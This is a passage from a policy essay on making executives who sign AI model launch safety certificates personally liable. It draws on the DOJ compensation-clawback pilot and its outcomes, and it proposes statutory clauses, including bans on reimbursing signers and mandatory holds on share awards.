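A board may not want to take money from a colleague. The US Justice Department tried to change this with a three-year pilot that reduced a company's fine when the company recovered or withheld pay. *The Criminal Division's Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks* (2023) sets out the terms.

The department reduced a company's fine by a dollar for each dollar of pay the company took from culpable employees, or from supervisors who knew about the misconduct or deliberately ignored it. If an honest attempt failed, prosecutors could still allow a credit of up to 25 percent of the sum the company had sought. A company with a $100 million fine that was trying to recover $10 million would pay $90 million at first. If it recovered the full $10 million, it would owe nothing more. If it recovered nothing, it would owe another $7.5 million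 to $10 million, depending on the credit prosecutors allowed.

The credit can make an unattractive claim worth pursuing. Suppose a developer has a 20 percent chance of recovering the officer's $30 million, and the lawsuit would cost $8 million. Without the credit, the expected recovery is $6 million, so the developer loses $2 million on average. With the credit, each recovered dollar is worth two, so the developer gains $4 million on average, or up to $10 million if prosecutors also give the maximum credit for failed attempts. These figures hold only if the company's own fine is at least $30 million, because the credit can't exceed the fine.

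Halfway through the pilot, the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement Note* reported that 16 companies had agreed to include compliance in their pay systems, as the pilot required of every company that settled. Only three had received a reduction in their fine:

| Company | Fine | Reduction | Reduction as a share of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albemarle, a chemicals maker | Almost $100 million | About $763,000 | 0.8 percent |
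| SAP, a software company | $119 million | $109,000 | 0.1 percent |
| TD Bank | $1.43 billion | About $2 million | 0.1 percent |

The figures for Albemarle and SAP come from Legal Dive, and the TD Bank fine comes from the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Justice Puts Clawbacks Pilot Program Into Practice* (2023), Albemarle's reduction was the first under the pilot and reflected bonuses withheld from 16 employees involved in bribery.

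The Department of Justice reported that all three companies withheld pay and that none recovered money already paid out, although Argentieri had earlier described TD Bank's bonuses as clawed back in *Principal Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*. Albemarle could withhold bonuses because it already had a procedure for freezing those of suspects. Companies told the department that lawsuits to recover pay can cost more than they bring in. Three companies are a small sample, but their experience suggests that holding a signer's awards works better than trying to recover a bonus later.

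TD Bank's later conduct casts doubt on how much the credit mattered. *TD Bank withheld $20 million from executives, employees* (Rubenfeld, 2025) reports that by February 2025 the bank had withheld nearly $20 million more, which exceeded the credit still available to it. The bank evidently had other reasons to cut pay. A bank that has just pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money needs to show regulators and shareholders that it has penalized someone. Banking Dive reported that its departing chief executive, Bharat Masrani, received no bonus or shares for 2024 and that his pay fell by 89 percent, from $13.3 million to $1.5 million.

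Defence lawyers were unconvinced by the pilot. Wells argued in *Clawing Back the DOJ's Compensation Clawback Pilot Program* that the fine reduction failed, in principle and in practice, to reward companies or to shift the cost of penalties away from shareholders. The small reductions support the claim that it failed in practice.

A credit is worth adding to a compulsory clawback for launch certificates, but it would be a poor substitute for one. The credit should cover no more than half of the company's fine, or a developer could escape most of its punishment by taking the signer's pay. The legislature should also copy the pilot's warning about good faith, whose example is a company that pursues only whistleblowers or people it suspects of cooperating with the government.

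The credit should be in the statute, because a department can change its policies quickly. The pilot's three years ended in March 2026, and a drafter can't assume that the credit has survived. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that in the same month the department announced a policy for all its criminal cases against companies, which replaced its divisions' separate corporate enforcement policies.

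### More detection, larger stakes and other penalties

After these changes, the officer could lose the $5 million fine, the $30 million of recent pay and the $60 million of awards, or $95 million in all. The chance of enforcement would have to be about 53 percent to offset a gain of $50 million.

Random checks could raise the chance of being caught that high, even when nobody has been hurt. Suppose the regulator re-examined half of all certificates and always noticed when a developer had not finished a test. The checks would catch the officer 50 percent of the time, and the original 10 percent chance would apply to the other half of cases, for a total of 55 percent. The expected cost would be about $52 million, slightly more than the gain. If 20 developers each launched five models a year, the regulator would have to make 50 checks, which is a lot of work but not an unreasonable amount.

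SB 1047 would have made such checks easier by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for five years after the model was withdrawn. It would also have protected employees, including corporate officers, who reported violations to the state's attorney general. Such checks work well for statements of fact but are much less reliable for the opinion that a model is safe.

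A legislature could also take away the gain itself. If a signer who is caught has to give up the profit from the launch as well as the $95 million, the necessary chance of enforcement falls:

| Signer's gain from launching early | Chance needed if the signer keeps the gain | Chance needed if the signer must also return it |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| $50 million | 53 percent | 34 percent |
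| $500 million | Impossible | 84 percent |

The bottom row matters for founders. Requiring them to return the gain makes deterrence possible, but only if the regulator catches almost every false certificate.

A founder usually gains from a rise in the value of shares they haven't sold, and nobody can say how much of that rise came from one launch. A simpler rule would make a founder who signs, or who controls the company, set aside a fixed percentage of their shares for the holding period. One percent of a $20 billion stake is $200 million. At a 10 percent chance of enforcement, the expected cost is $20 million, more than twice what all the changes together would cost the hypothetical officer.

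The law should also include penalties that nobody else can bear for the executive. The most usable is a ban on certifying models and taking part in release decisions. Regulators would probably hesitate to remove a founder from a company, because investors and employees would suffer too. A narrower ban leaves the founder in the job without control over launches. The ban could apply to serious carelessness as well as dishonesty.

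Prison should be reserved for knowingly false statements of fact, which are the easiest to prove.

### Honest signers who refuse, and juniors who agree

An honest signer could lose money if the regulator made a mistake. If the chance of a wrongful finding were 1 percent, an officer with $95 million at stake would lose $950,000 on average by signing. Anyone who dislikes risk would want more than that in extra pay, and some people would refuse the job.

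Higher pay is acceptable if it comes as salary, because the officer would still lose the $95 million for lying. Refusals and needless delays are more worrying. An officer who bears the loss from a bad launch and gets little of the benefit from a good one has a reason to block models that are probably safe. The sums recovered under Rule 10D-1 have been too small to show how often this would happen.

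Allowing signers to record their doubts would reduce the pressure. An officer could certify that the developer had completed nine of ten required tests, explain why the tenth was inconclusive, and leave the board to decide whether to launch. The officer could not lose pay over the problem they had disclosed, and the regulator would know what to investigate. Lawyers would quickly produce a standard list of doubts for every certificate, so a doubt should count only if the signer names the test, its result and the question it left open.

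A developer might also have the launch certified by somebody with little authority and little to lose. SB 1047 guarded against this by setting a minimum rank for the signer, but a rank requirement alone is easy to evade because a company can give anyone the title. The Future of Life Institute's phrase about day-to-day managerial authority over release is a useful addition because it depends on what the person does. A law that combines the two would require the signer to be a senior officer with the power to stop the launch.

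### Model wording

These clauses cover the main choices. A complete statute would also need definitions, the size of each penalty and a right of appeal.

1. Before releasing a covered model, the developer shall file a certificate signed by its responsible officer. The officer shall list the required tests, state whether the developer completed each one, confirm having read the results, give an opinion on whether the model meets the safety requirements, and describe any specific doubt.
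2. The responsible officer is the chief technology officer, or a more senior executive, who has day-to-day authority to stop the release.
3. No person may pay, insure or otherwise make good a signer's penalty under this Act, directly or indirectly, and no signer may seek or accept such a payment. This clause applies despite any other law or contract.
4. The developer may advance a signer's reasonable legal costs. A signer who knew that the certificate was false shall repay them, and the developer may not waive repayment.
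5. If the regulator finds, after a hearing, that a statement of fact in the certificate was false, the signer shall return all incentive pay received in the 12 months before and the 12 months after signing, unless the signer proves reasonable care. The same applies if the signer did not honestly hold the stated opinion on reasonable grounds. The regulator may reduce the amount for a signer who was only careless.
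6. The developer shall hold every share award that is unvested when the officer signs until the model has been in general use for two years, but no award for more than two years past its vesting date. The signer forfeits these awards if clause 5 applies.
7. Nothing in this Act prevents insurance from compensating victims. An insurer shall pay their damages up to the policy's limit even if the signer lied, and may recover the payment from the signer.

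### A checklist for drafters

- Which other laws require or allow the company to pay? A California statute should name section 2802 of the state's Labor Code, which may otherwise oblige the employer to reimburse the fine, and section 221, which may block the clawback. California can't rewrite Delaware's or Texas's corporate law, which is another reason to punish the signer for accepting the money.
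- Could federal law override the ban? The U.S. House of Representatives bill would pre-empt some state duties on AI developers, but it spares generally applicable laws that don't target them. A state could therefore put the ban on reimbursement in a law that covers regulatory fines in every industry.
- Can the company pay under another name? SpaceX's template provides for "contribution" when indemnity is unavailable. The definition of payment should include contributions, loans, forgiven debts and money from a captive insurer.
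- Can the signer buy a policy personally? The ban should cover the executive who buys it and the insurer that sells it, and it should also cover private deals that pay out when held shares are forfeited.
- Will a raise make up for the loss? TD Bank cut the variable pay of its top US executive, Leo Salom, by 35 percent for 2024 and also announced a $2 million share award that depended on targets for 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *TD Cuts Top US Executive's Bonus in Wake of Laundering Scandal* (2025). An outsider can't easily tell whether such an award replaces the lost pay or rewards new work. The law could treat any unusual award within two years of a penalty as reimbursement unless the company proves otherwise.
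- What happens if the signer resigns before anyone investigates? The held shares should stay with the company, severance terms should not release them early, and the duty to return pay should continue after the signer leaves. If a rival developer replaces the forfeited shares, the replacement should be subject to the same hold.
- Do old contracts still apply? The ban should override existing indemnities and policies for any certificate signed after the law takes effect.
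- Can the developer avoid signing? SB 1047 did not require a new statement for a model derived from one that already had a statement. The FRONTIER Act's approach is safer, because a developer must publish a new report after any substantial modification. A launch certificate law should follow it, and should also require a certificate before a developer puts a powerful model to work inside the company.
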